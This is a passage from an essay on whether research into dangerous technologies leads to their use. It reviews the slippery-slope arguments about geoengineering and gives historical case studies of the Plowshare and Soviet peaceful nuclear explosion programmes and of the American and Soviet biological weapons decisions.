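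The history of the atomic bomb supports this point. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from a spy at Los Alamos, and British scientists had worked there themselves. Even with instructions and a working example, both countries needed years to build their own bombs, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Part of that effort, though, went into building factories and obtaining nuclear material.

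If tacit skill matters this much, it will decay when designers retire without training successors. If a fifth of a field's experts left each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would remain after five years and about a tenth after ten. Ability would then fall without research, so a programme that only keeps its staff in practice has an enabling effect even if it discovers nothing.

A later team, however, would know that the task was possible, and it would have old records and better computers. The decay also depends on where the ability is stored. An AI model keeps its abilities as long as someone keeps its files and can run them, even if the people who trained it have left. Knowledge of hazards can also be tacit, so closing a programme may disperse the people best able to recognise a dangerous mistake. Laboratories can use the same argument to protect their budgets, by warning that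 a cut would destroy skills the country may need.

### What the slippery-slope argument has to prove

All these mechanisms describe ways in which research could make use more likely. Whether they justify stopping the research depends on how one states the argument. Callies (2019), in *The Slippery Slope Argument against Geoengineering Research*, examines a version about stratospheric aerosol injection that runs roughly as follows:

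1. Research on the technology will lead to its use.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against using it.
3. Therefore, people should not research it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Callies doubts them. He cites failed drug compounds and South Africa's dismantled bomb as evidence against the first. On the second, he accepts that there are decisive reasons against use now, when so little is known about the effects. But to claim that there will always be such reasons, one would have to weigh all the harms and benefits under future conditions, and he thinks more research may be the only way to do that.

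Callies takes the slippery slope as a reason for regulation, not for a moratorium. Among other measures, he proposes a body that must approve each move from the laboratory to field trials and from there to small-scale use, by a majority, a larger majority or a unanimous vote. A unanimity rule would be the best protection against enthusiastic insiders, but it would let a single cautious member block worthwhile work. He puts most weight on giving the public an official voice, as a check on insiders who fail to stop research when they should.

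Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, replies that Callies has chosen too easy a target. Jamieson did call the path to use "inexorable", but Andow thinks a charitable reader should not take that literally. The real worry, on this view, is that once research is under way, the decision to use the technology will not respond enough to the moral reasons against it. Andow restates the argument in roughly these terms:

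1. There is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated research programme will create this kind of momentum and so lead to catastrophe.
2. The right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, which may include not doing whatever poses the threat.
3. Therefore, people should take precautions, which include not starting such a programme unless regulation can counter the momentum.

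This version does not require research to lead to use even most of the time, so South Africa's restraint no longer refutes it. The drug industry is relevant because regulators reject some compounds as unsafe, which shows that institutions can make a research process respond to bad results. But Callies himself noted in 2019 that no regulatory body oversaw geoengineering research.

The second premise is the weakest part of Andow's version. Severe climate change is also a credible threat, and so is the panicked use of an untested technology, which Bodansky and Parker fear. A precautionary principle that forbids research because of one danger might require it because of another. Andow does not defend the principle and accepts that any version of it will be controversial. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette would replace slippery slope arguments with a careful comparison of harms and benefits. Andow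 answers that precaution is meant for cases in which nobody can predict the outcomes well enough to make that comparison.

The two versions need different evidence. The one Callies attacks needs evidence that programmes like this almost always end in use, and that use would be wrong in any circumstances likely to arise. A handful of abandoned technologies would refute it. Andow's version needs evidence that a mechanism for the momentum exists, that it operates in the kind of research under discussion, and that the result could be catastrophic. Andow therefore criticises the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which in 2022 reported "low agreement" on whether SRM research would create a slippery slope. Andow thinks the panel should have assessed whether the threat was credible.

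Without a standard for "credible", any plausible story would be enough to stop research. One test is how likely use would be after research had produced strong evidence against it. If that chance is close to zero, the process responds to evidence and Andow's worry has little force, even if many other programmes end in use. A high chance would be reason to worry even if most programmes were cancelled, since they may have been cancelled for lack of money. The most informative cases are therefore programmes whose research produced strong evidence against use, provided that the records show whether that evidence affected what happened next.

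## Case history: nuclear excavation in the United States and the Soviet Union

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, a US federal agency that made nuclear weapons and promoted civilian nuclear power, started Plowshare, a programme of peaceful nuclear explosions. It gave most of the work to its weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Over the next two decades, scientists and engineers gathered strong evidence against digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Some of the officials who received this evidence left minutes and letters that show how they responded.

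The main objection to nuclear excavation, radioactivity, was raised before the programme began. In 1950 Fred Reines, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, considered using atomic explosives for canals and mining, and judged that radioactivity would make such uses "extremely limited in scope". *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 2000) describes how the hydrogen bomb revived the idea. It gets most of its energy from fusion, which uses cheap fuel and leaves almost no long-lived radioactivity, although it needs a small fission explosion to set it off. After Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, Livermore scientists began to consider blasting a rival canal through Israel's Negev desert. They calculated that this would take 520 explosions, according to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024).

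### How a buried explosion digs a hole

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it within a few hundredths of a second. The hot gas pushes the surrounding rock outwards and makes a cavity. If the explosion is deep enough, the cavity stops growing within a few tenths of a second. The rock then springs back and presses in on the cavity, closing the cracks through which gas could escape (US Office of Technology Assessment, *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, 1989).

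To make a crater, an engineer has to place the explosive nearer the surface. Gas from the explosion then lifts the ground into a dome, bursts through and throws the rock outwards. Some of the rock falls back into the hole, and the rest forms a raised lip. The gas escapes through the same opening and carries radioactive material into the air.

American weapons testers later adopted a rule of thumb for containing an explosion. Its depth in feet should be about 400 times the cube root of its yield in kilotons, where a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. By this rule, a 104-kiloton explosion needs a depth of about 570 metres. Livermore buried an explosive of that size only 194 metres deep for Sedan, Plowshare's largest crater test.

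Engineers could reduce the amount of radioactivity that escaped but not eliminate it. About 20% escaped in the first Soviet crater test and 3.5% in the second, where the explosive was buried a little deeper for its yield. Designers could also make the explosive cleaner. Plowshare devoted nine tests between 1963 and 1970 to a design that would release only as much fission debris as a 20-ton fission explosion.

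### Project Chariot

Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, became Livermore's director in 1958 and was Plowshare's best-known advocate. According to the Nevada National Security Site, by the end of that year he had outlined plans for two harbours and a canal in Alaska, a channel through a Pacific reef, and several oil and mining schemes. Chariot, the first that officials seriously considered, would have used explosions totalling 2.4 megatons to make a harbour at Cape Thompson, on Alaska's north-west coast.

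The harbour had little commercial purpose. Ice closed that coast about nine months of the year, and the coal Teller hoped to export lay far away. Teller toured Alaska to promote Chariot, and told people to "drop us a card" if they had a mountain in the wrong place. In Popular Science's *When the U.S. almost nuked Alaska*, the historian Scott Kaufman calls the project "both an end in itself and a means to an end".

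The Inupiat village of Point Hope was about 48 kilometres from the site. Its residents hunted caribou on the land the commission wanted, and they knew that an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 had spread fallout over inhabited islands. They formed a village council, wrote letters of protest and confronted commission officials at a meeting in March 1960 (Pell, 2023, *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?*).

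Biologists at the University of Alaska had meanwhile complained that nobody planned to study the effects on wildlife and people. The commission agreed to pay for such studies, and researchers carried out more than 40 between 1959 and 1962. They found that lichens captured fallout very efficiently. Caribou ate the lichens, and people ate the caribou. Local people already carried raised levels of radioactivity from weapons tests elsewhere, although nobody had exploded a nuclear device near Cape Thompson. A forecast based only on how thinly Chariot's fallout would settle on the ground could therefore have badly understated how much would reach them.

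Two of the biologists lost their university jobs for their dissent. Les Viereck resigned from the contract work in protest in 1961, and the university declined to keep him on its staff, according to the University of Alaska's *Look before detonating nukes*. The next year the university fired William Pruitt, who had resisted changes to his report to the commission and criticised Chariot in public. It gave both men honorary doctorates in 1993. The commission eventually published the studies in a 1,200-page volume in 1966.

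The commission dropped Chariot in August 1962. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site* attributes the decision to strong public opposition and says officials also considered information from other Plowshare work. That probably included the Sedan test, which had left a large crater for engineers to measure a month earlier. Point Hope's protests had begun before most of the biologists' results were available, so the research did not create the opposition. But it showed how fallout would reach the villagers, and it brought them scientific allies. In 1960 some of the biologists had helped found the Alaska Conservation Society, which organised against the project.

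In 1962, government scientists studying the hazards brought soil contaminated with fallout from Nevada to the site to learn how radioactive material moved through wet ground. They added to the hazards by leaving about 15,000 pounds of contaminated soil buried there, and villagers learned of it only 30 years later (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

### From Sedan to Schooner

Livermore fired Sedan in the Nevada desert on 6 July 1962. The explosion moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater roughly 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. The test succeeded as a demonstration of digging, but the wind carried detectable fallout as far as Illinois. Radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, turned up in milk in Utah. State officials threatened to take contaminated food off the market and bill the Atomic Energy Commission.

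Plowshare's leaders worked on cleaner explosives to reduce the fallout, but they also thought people misunderstood the danger. Teller wrote in 1963 of "exaggerated and unwarranted fears". That year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited any nuclear explosion that sent radioactive debris across a national border. The commission interpreted this to allow crater tests if the debris that reached other countries was too slight to be traced to a recent explosion.

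In 1965 a test called Palanquin unexpectedly blew open a crater and sent debris about 2,500 metres above it. The cloud nearly drifted into Canada. Three more crater tests followed in 1968. Cabriolet, in January, tested a small explosion in hard, dry rock. Buggy, in March, used five explosives in a line, 46 metres apart, to dig a trench like a short stretch of canal. Schooner, in December, was a 30-kiloton explosion in wet rock that spread radioactivity beyond the test site.

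No crater test took place after that. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, presents this as a consequence of Schooner. But the minutes of a presidential canal commission, cited by the historian Christine Keiner in *Deep Cut* (2020), show that officials were still considering a 170-kiloton crater test, Sturtevant, in October 1969. Some feared that it would violate the treaty. One commissioner wanted it to go ahead partly because cancelling it would weaken the American position in negotiations with Panama. The Nixon administration let the season of suitable weather pass in early 1970 without firing it.

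### The canal commission changes its mind

Congress had created the commission in 1964 to study a sea-level canal without locks that could replace the Panama Canal. *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964), an engineering paper, estimated that nuclear explosives could cut excavation costs by as much as 90% and total costs by about 65%.

The eventual plan for Panama required about 250 explosions with a combined yield of 120 megatons, more than 1,100 times that of Sedan. People would have had to leave some 16,000 square kilometres during the work and for several months afterwards. Pell gives an estimate of up to 30,000 evacuees.

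Engineers surveying the preferred nuclear route in eastern Panama also found that much of it ran through clay shale, a weak rock in which the steep sides of a blasted channel might slump. Livermore's scientists ran more experiments and remained hopeful. Raymond Hill, a water engineer and member of the canal commission, visited them and concluded that much of their case was "wishful thinking". In January 1969 officials from the Atomic Energy Commission complained that the canal commission's draft report was too negative. Hill replied that the time was coming when the commissioners would be deceiving people.

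John Kelly, who represented the Atomic Energy Commission, tried again in March 1970. Soviet physicists had told him that explosions squeezed water out of clay shale and made its slopes more stable. Hill answered that nobody had made such a slope long enough ago to know whether it would last. That July he summed up the commission's work on nuclear excavation by saying that "we proved the opposite of what we expected". The final report, in December 1970, advised President Nixon not to base canal policy on nuclear excavation becoming available, and recommended digging a canal by ordinary methods for $2.88 billion.

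This is the best evidence in the American record that findings deterred use. The commissioners started out in favour of nuclear digging, and several said so in their meetings. They had settled on conventional methods by August 1969, when they told a panel of biologists what they would recommend. That was before the National Environmental Policy Act became law in January 1970 and before the first Earth Day that April, so that year's wave of environmental politics can't explain the change. The commissioners also had little sympathy for environmentalists, whom Hill called "the birds and bees boys". According to the Environment & Society Portal, their report described political and public-relations obstacles as ones the government could probably overcome.

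The findings did not persuade everyone who saw them. The canal commission was a temporary body with no laboratory to keep open, but Livermore and the Atomic Energy Commission had an interest in continuing the research, and they still believed they could manage the clay shale. The canal commissioners also kept the discovery from Panama to protect their bargaining position, so the country with the most at stake could not consider it.

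Even with suitable geology, the nuclear canal might not have been built. Panamanian and Colombian officials rejected nuclear methods. The study also forecast that traffic would not fill the existing canal until 1995, and according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, plans for a new canal were shelved because of this forecast.

### What kept Plowshare going

Plowshare ran 27 tests with 35 explosives between 1961 and 1973. As hopes for excavation faded, its leaders turned to natural gas. They planned to crack rock deep underground with explosions so that trapped gas would flow more freely. The first such test, Gasbuggy in New Mexico in 1967, raised production several times over but contaminated the gas with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that nobody could filter out.

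Two tests in Colorado followed, in 1969 and 1973. Companies paid most of the costs and never sold any of the gas. By 1974 the programme and its partners had spent about $82 million on the three tests, and 25 years of production would recover only an estimated 15% to 40% of that. The government closed Plowshare in 1977.

The programme continued for 15 years after fallout from Sedan reached Utah's milk. One explanation is momentum. The laboratory had trained staff, special explosives and a famous advocate in Teller, and it could always propose another application when one failed. The programme's sponsor was also responsible for radiation safety. But many of Plowshare's explosions closely resembled weapons tests, and it used a laboratory and test site that would have existed anyway, so it was easier to keep than a programme that needed its own. Industry support was weak. After Gasbuggy, the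 government raised the share of field costs that companies had to pay from 50% to 90%, which discouraged most of them from taking part.

Plowshare also gave the American government a reason to seek legal protection for a technology it had not yet used. From 1958 its negotiators tried to secure an exception for peaceful explosions in any ban on nuclear testing, and their first draft of the 1963 treaty contained one. The Soviet side refused, and the Americans dropped the exception.

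### The Soviet programme

In 1958 a Soviet delegate denounced Plowshare as a cover for weapons tests. In 1965 the Soviet Union began its own programme, which became much larger than Plowshare. Nordyke, who wrote his history for Livermore and thinks well of the technology, counts 122 Soviet explosions between 1965 and 1988, using about 128 explosives for some 13 purposes.

Ten of these were excavation tests. The first, Chagan, was a 140-kiloton explosion in a dry river bed in Kazakhstan in January 1965. It made a crater 408 metres wide and 100 metres deep, which filled with meltwater in the spring and is still used to water cattle. Monitors detected radioactivity from the test over Japan, but Soviet officials told the Americans that too little had escaped for any to have crossed the border. Soviet officials saw a need for more than 50 such reservoirs but never built another.

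A larger plan was to send water from the Pechora River, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Volga basin and the shrinking Caspian Sea. Several hundred nuclear explosives would dig the middle 65 kilometres of a 112-kilometre canal, for a third to half of the usual cost. In 1971 Soviet scientists tested the idea on the canal's route with three 15-kiloton explosives placed in a row. The test, called Taiga, produced a trench 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but the waterlogged sides slid in and left it only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout and protested.

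Like the clay shale in Panama, this was strong evidence that the ground was unsuitable for nuclear excavation. Soviet scientists stayed optimistic and restated their plans for the canal in 1975. Soviet diplomats insisted that a 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions allow group explosions with a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, and cited the canal as the reason. The last excavation tests, two attempts to make dams, took place in 1974, but the canal remained an official plan for years afterwards. The government largely gave it up by the mid-1980s, after academics and officials had objected to the environmental effects of moving so much water south, which did not depend on how the canal was dug.

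The Soviet Union did move from research to use in applications other than excavation. It set off 39 explosions to map the Earth's deep structure with shock waves, and 25 to make underground storage cavities for the gas industry. Others sealed four burning or leaking gas wells that engineers had failed to close by other means. Almost half the cavities at two sites in salt failed, and an explosion in Siberia in 1978 vented radioactive gas and particles when the permafrost around the shaft melted. The programme continued despite these problems, with its last explosion in September 1988. The next year the government suspended weapons tests to support its call for a worldwide ban, and apparently applied the suspension to peaceful explosions too.

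### What ended Plowshare

Four explanations compete for the end of the American programme, and they fit different parts of it.

The 1963 test ban treaty was a serious obstacle to excavation. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate that digging a canal in a small country would be impossible unless governments renegotiated the treaty. But crater tests continued for five more years, and the treaty barely affected deep explosions for gas. Its main effect was to make the test results matter more, because even a little debris drifting into Canada, which would otherwise have been an embarrassment, could now breach international law.

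Findings about radioactivity and rock were therefore more than a pretext for abandoning nuclear excavation, at least in the case of the canal. The Soviet case supports this, because excavation tests disappointed there too and stopped within a few years of the American ones, even though the programme was secret and local people seldom knew enough to protest. It also suggests that findings have more effect when somebody outside the programme has to judge them. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the canal commission, and it kept its excavation plans for a decade after the evidence had turned against them. The two countries differed in many other ways, however, so comparing them can't settle whether outside judgement made the difference.

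Cost explains the end of the gas tests better than the end of excavation, for which cost estimates had always been low. But the gas was a poor investment partly because customers would not accept any added radioactivity. The Atomic Energy Commission conceded in its final report on Plowshare, quoted in Distillations, that "the whole concept tends to appall people". The Soviet government could keep using contained explosions for 15 years after the last American one because it did not have to win over customers or voters.

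Public opposition stopped some individual projects, including Chariot and Ketch. Project Ketch was a plan to create a gas store under a state forest in Pennsylvania with a 24-kiloton explosion. At a public meeting in April 1968, the audience questioned the project's supporters for more than three and a half hours. A labour union presented a petition with 4,600 signatures. Within three months the gas company withdrew its application to lease the site.

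People in Pennsylvania and at Point Hope already feared fallout because of weapons tests, so their opposition didn't depend on Plowshare's findings. It did depend on Plowshare planning explosions near their homes. The proposal for 520 explosions in the Negev stayed on paper and provoked no comparable campaign. Because field tests needed a site, the research gave people a specific project to fight long before anyone proposed to dig a working canal, and it deterred use partly in this way. The research also did some of the damage that turned people against it. The Sedan test contaminated milk in Utah with radioactive iodine, which is how the state's health officials learned about the problem.

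Without Plowshare, the chance of anyone digging a nuclear canal in 1970 would have been close to zero, because it would have required years of crater tests. The early work raised that chance enough that Congress paid for a study whose members expected a nuclear canal. Later findings and protests lowered it again. The research therefore had a large deterring effect compared with the hopes of 1964, but it can have had almost none in the United States compared with no research at all, because there was hardly any chance of use to remove.

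Plowshare may have done more to enable nuclear excavation abroad than in the United States. Nordyke thinks that Slavsky must have known about Plowshare when he ordered the Chagan test, and that rivalry with the American canal may have inspired the Soviet one. But a Soviet engineer had been promoting nuclear canals since 1954, so the Soviet Union might have started without the American example.

Plowshare also influenced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. To win over reluctant countries, the United States suggested a clause that promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union supported it. India did not sign, but its scientists attended international meetings on the subject in the early 1970s and expressed an interest in using explosions to mine copper. In May 1974 India set off its first nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful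 experiment. Other governments protested that it was not. India had its own reasons for wanting a bomb, but it could describe the test as peaceful because the United States and the Soviet Union had spent years promoting the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions.

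## Case history: biological weapons programmes that ended in opposite decisions

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, after 27 years of work on them. By the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Both countries had studied these weapons for decades and knew how to make them, so having done the research can't explain why one stopped and the other expanded. The two governments differed in who judged the research, who stood to gain from more of it, and which enemies they worried about.

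### How the programmes began

The Soviet programme came first. In the 1920s Yakov Fishman, who headed the Red Army's chemical weapons agency, set up a small laboratory in Moscow to study biological warfare. In 1928 he sent the defence commissar a report that presented the laboratory's results as proof that biological warfare was feasible and included a plan for organising the work (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The army's ruling council then ordered offensive and defensive programmes and put Fishman's agency in charge of both. This resembles the pathway by which Tang expects research to shift power, since the people who did the research also recommended the programme and then ran it.

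No rival had forced the Soviet Union to start a biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that no other country had one in 1928 and that neither Germany nor the United States was yet an enemy. But Russian armies had recently lost more men to disease than to weapons, so their commanders already knew, without laboratory research, what an epidemic could do.

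Evidence of danger did not stop the work either. In 1937 the deputy director of the army's biological institute caught plague during vaccine research and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. Officials decided that the institute had endangered the capital, and moved it to an island about 350 kilometres away.

Other governments started biological weapons programmes because they feared that somebody else had. Germany's unsuccessful research advanced its enemies' programmes more than its own in this way. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on biological weapons, traces the sequence in *Biological warfare* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000), his review of a history by the science writer Ed Regis. Germany began research in the early 1930s, but Hitler took little interest and it never produced a practical weapon. Britain began in 1934 for fear of a German attack,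 and Canada and the United States followed in 1940 and 1942. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 biological bombs to use in retaliation if Germany struck first, but the factory was not ready by the time the war ended.

In Japan, research and use belonged to the same programme. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, persuaded his superiors to set up a secret establishment called Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, where his staff carried out cruel experiments on prisoners and Chinese villagers. In 1940 Japanese aircraft caused outbreaks of plague in Chinese towns and villages. Tucker calls these attacks field experiments, but they were also wartime use, because they spread disease among an enemy population. Officials had no stage between test and attack at which to weigh the findings. Japan is the clearest case of research on biological weapons leading to use, but its army was already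 fighting a brutal war in China and had given the researchers captives to experiment on, conditions that few other programmes have shared.

After the war, American officials gave Shiro Ishii, the head of Unit 731, immunity from prosecution in return for the unit's data. The Soviet programme also obtained Japanese information. According to Tucker, the American programme continued after 1945 because of bureaucratic momentum and fear of a covert attack.

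### The American review, from request to decision

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons by the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials settle foreign and military policy. According to the National Security Archive, Laird expected public criticism of the programmes. A nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong the year before and killed about 3,000 sheep, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing protests. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, supported the request, and the study began on 28 May. Nixon later said it was the first such review in more than 15 years.

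Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan reconstructed what followed in a case study for the National Defense University. The president's science advisers found that biological weapons had little military use. The Pentagon produced two papers that reached opposite conclusions. The Army Staff had no part in the review, although the Army ran the programme. This excluded an interested party, but also some of the people who knew most about the trials.

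The Pentagon's contribution was late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the papers, shows how closely Laird supervised the Pentagon's work. He reminded an assistant secretary that he had requested the study himself, and asked to be consulted as the papers on the main issues were drafted. He also wanted officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped together two programmes that he thought should be separate.

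On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials from the main agencies to review a draft. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep a full biological capability. Their representative, Admiral Frank Vannoy, also argued that purely defensive research was impossible because the country would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, thought researchers could separate defensive from offensive research by leaving out engineering development, which makes rapid production possible.

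Kissinger's briefing to Nixon on 17 November, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), set out four options. The United States could keep both lethal weapons and incapacitating ones, which were meant to make people ill for some days without killing most of them. It could keep only the incapacitating weapons. It could give up the weapons and either continue research for both attack and defence or confine research to defence. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it.

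The National Security Council met the next day. Nixon called the matter "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the stockpile, which he said cost little and might be needed for retaliation. But after others had spoken, he said the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and wanted at least a minimal defensive research programme. Laird said biological weapons had no deterrent value. Nixon asked for a simple statement within 48 hours, followed by a positive public one.

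A week later he renounced all use of biological weapons and ordered plans for destroying the stockpile. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The order of 25 November confined research to defence, but allowed work on "offensive aspects" needed to decide what defences were required. That exception kept part of the old programme's expertise in use, and the consequences became a public issue after the anthrax letters of 2001.

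### Whether the weapons had failed

Two popular explanations of Nixon's decision give research opposite roles. One, the official reason, is that decades of research had shown the weapons to be unreliable. Nixon said their effects were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable, and that they could cause global epidemics.

Tucker calls these claims "demonstrably false". Large trials at sea in the 1960s had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably and that an attack on a whole city was feasible, and the diseases in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person. He therefore finds it plausible that Nixon gave up the weapons and called them useless to discourage weak countries from copying them. Those countries might otherwise have used a cheap weapon that could kill on this scale to offset American nuclear weapons. On this view, research deterred the United States from keeping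 the weapons by showing that they worked.

The documents give some support to both explanations. A staff summary for the October meeting, which the National Security Council kept top secret, called biological weapons "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable". McRae said there was little data on their effectiveness. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, told Nixon that the government did not know how a disease would spread. These remarks describe a lack of evidence more than proof that the weapons failed. The options paper of 10 November also listed uncertain control as an argument against the weapons, but a footnote added that tests so far showed control was possible except in a strategic attack.

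But Vannoy told the October meeting that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and everyone present agreed that a country could acquire them before nuclear weapons. A draft policy paper from the Johnson administration, which the State Department has published, had already proposed ways to reduce the risk that American work on biological weapons would encourage other countries to acquire them.

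In the minutes, Vannoy stressed the weapons' power and wanted to keep them, while McRae and DuBridge doubted their usefulness and wanted to give them up. This counts against the view that Nixon's advisers wanted to give up the weapons because they worked, since the officials who thought they worked should then have argued for renunciation. Neither the options paper nor Kissinger's briefing gives the danger of imitation as a reason to abandon the weapons, and nobody raised it in the minutes of 18 November. Those papers were top secret, so the officials who wrote them had little reason to hide such a motive. Kissinger came closest to giving this reason in October, when he called the programme's low priority a form of "tacit arms control".

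The documents better support the explanation that the weapons could kill but served no military purpose. According to the staff summary, they had "no clearly defined military utility", partly because they were unreliable, but also because they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war and a counterattack would take too long to have an effect. DuBridge allowed perhaps two weeks for an enemy attack to cause illness and another two for retaliation. Nixon would probably have made the same decision without the secret trials of the 1960s, because it was already known that diseases take time to develop and that the United States had nuclear weapons.

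### Why chemical weapons survived the same review

The same officials decided to keep chemical weapons, even though they had the same nuclear arsenal and the same critics to placate. They renounced first use but kept a stockpile for deterrence and retaliation. This comparison is in some ways more informative than one with the Soviet Union, because so much else was equal.

Officials had two military reasons to treat chemical and biological weapons differently. Chemical weapons act quickly and over a limited area, so commanders could imagine using them on a battlefield. American intelligence also had evidence of Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but no evidence of exercises with biological ones.

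Chemical weapons also had stronger support. Tucker and Mahan found that biological weapons had few powerful backers beyond the Army's Chemical Corps and the Army Chief of Staff. Laird and Wheeler both defended chemical weapons on 18 November, and Laird complained that people who opposed biological warfare tended to oppose chemical warfare too. Giving up biological weapons could therefore help protect chemical weapons. The biological programme was also small. Wheeler said its agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and he measured its stockpile in pounds, while the chemical stockpile was about 30,000 tons.

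These causes are hard to separate, since a weapon with no clear purpose would attract few backers. Yet the lack of strong support for the research must have made the decision easier to carry out. Nixon suggested moving some of the work to the civilian health department, which he said "relaxes the scientists", and the government began turning laboratories into centres for cancer research. This gave other work options to people who might have resisted the decision because of their jobs.

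### Soviet biologists and the General Staff

Soviet biologists had fewer alternatives. The state was their only funder, and by the late 1960s they had fallen far behind the West. One Soviet scientist quoted by Zilinskas had noticed that the US Congress was giving geneticists $10 million from the 1971 budget. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young biochemist with excellent Communist Party connections, wanted his country to catch up in genetic engineering. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that only a military purpose would bring in enough money.

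Ovchinnikov was well placed to make the case, as one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party leadership that the new biology was vital to national defence, modelling his appeal on a 1938 memorandum that urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons. He is said to have remarked that a request to fund ten medicines would get nowhere, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several former colleagues said he was not interested in weapons research for its own sake, but used it to gain influence and direct money to scientists he favoured.

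The Soviet scientists proposed weapons in order to fund their research, which reverses the usual slippery slope, where research findings lead scientists towards weapons. American officials were judging existing weapons with known delays and uncertainties, whereas Ovchinnikov could promise that genetic engineering would produce better ones. Genetic engineering had barely been tried, so no trial result could yet contradict him. Nearly 20 years later, the promise was still largely unfulfilled. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted entirely of strains that had not been genetically modified.

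The evidence for Ovchinnikov's role is indirect. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described the memorandum, had never read it and relied on what friends told him. The remark about medicines may be apocryphal. Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme, interviewed scientists from its civilian branch, but these scientists lacked the clearance to know how the top decisions were made. A small release of internal papers, described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), concerns the cover-up of the programme's last years, but the documents from around 1970 remain closed.

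Zilinskas himself doesn't think the biologists could have done it alone. The military's General Staff had the final say on new weapons, and it had its own reasons to want these. It believed that the United States was ahead in the most important strategic weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the General Staff worried about holding a 4,300-kilometre frontier against a much larger population. It also included an enthusiast for biological weapons, General Yefim Smirnov. American generals had no comparable hostile neighbour and had to reckon with Congress and the press. Because the two countries differed in so many ways, we can't tell from their opposite decisions how much the biologists' lobbying mattered. Without Ovchinnikov, the generals might still have expanded the programme, though perhaps with less genetics in it.

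### What American work contributed to the Soviet programme

American research probably helped the Soviet weapons programme more than any other foreign programme. After the war, Soviet scientists learned from two books by a leading member of the American wartime programme. Leitenberg adds that the Pentagon carelessly published technical details of its weapons in 1962 and 1972, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied them. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before Nixon closed it in 1969.

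The United States may also have encouraged Soviet work by deception. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

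Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The timing makes this a fair question, because the false reports reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov was said to be making his case, and the leadership approved the expansion a few months after the reports ended. Soviet officials distrusted the American renunciation. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former weapons laboratories and complained that the visit had been superficial.

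Leitenberg nevertheless concludes that the deception did not influence the decision. He bases this on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, who might not remember, or admit, that a hoax had fooled them. Party documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, and he says they do not show whether it had any effect. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that the deception gave Soviet advocates an argument they could have used, based on research that did not exist.

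### A treaty that left research alone

Nixon's decision made possible the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Britain had proposed such a ban in July 1969, and Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* committed the United States to the proposal's principles. American officials had already realized that they could support the British draft only if the United States gave up offensive work. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, then changed its position in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

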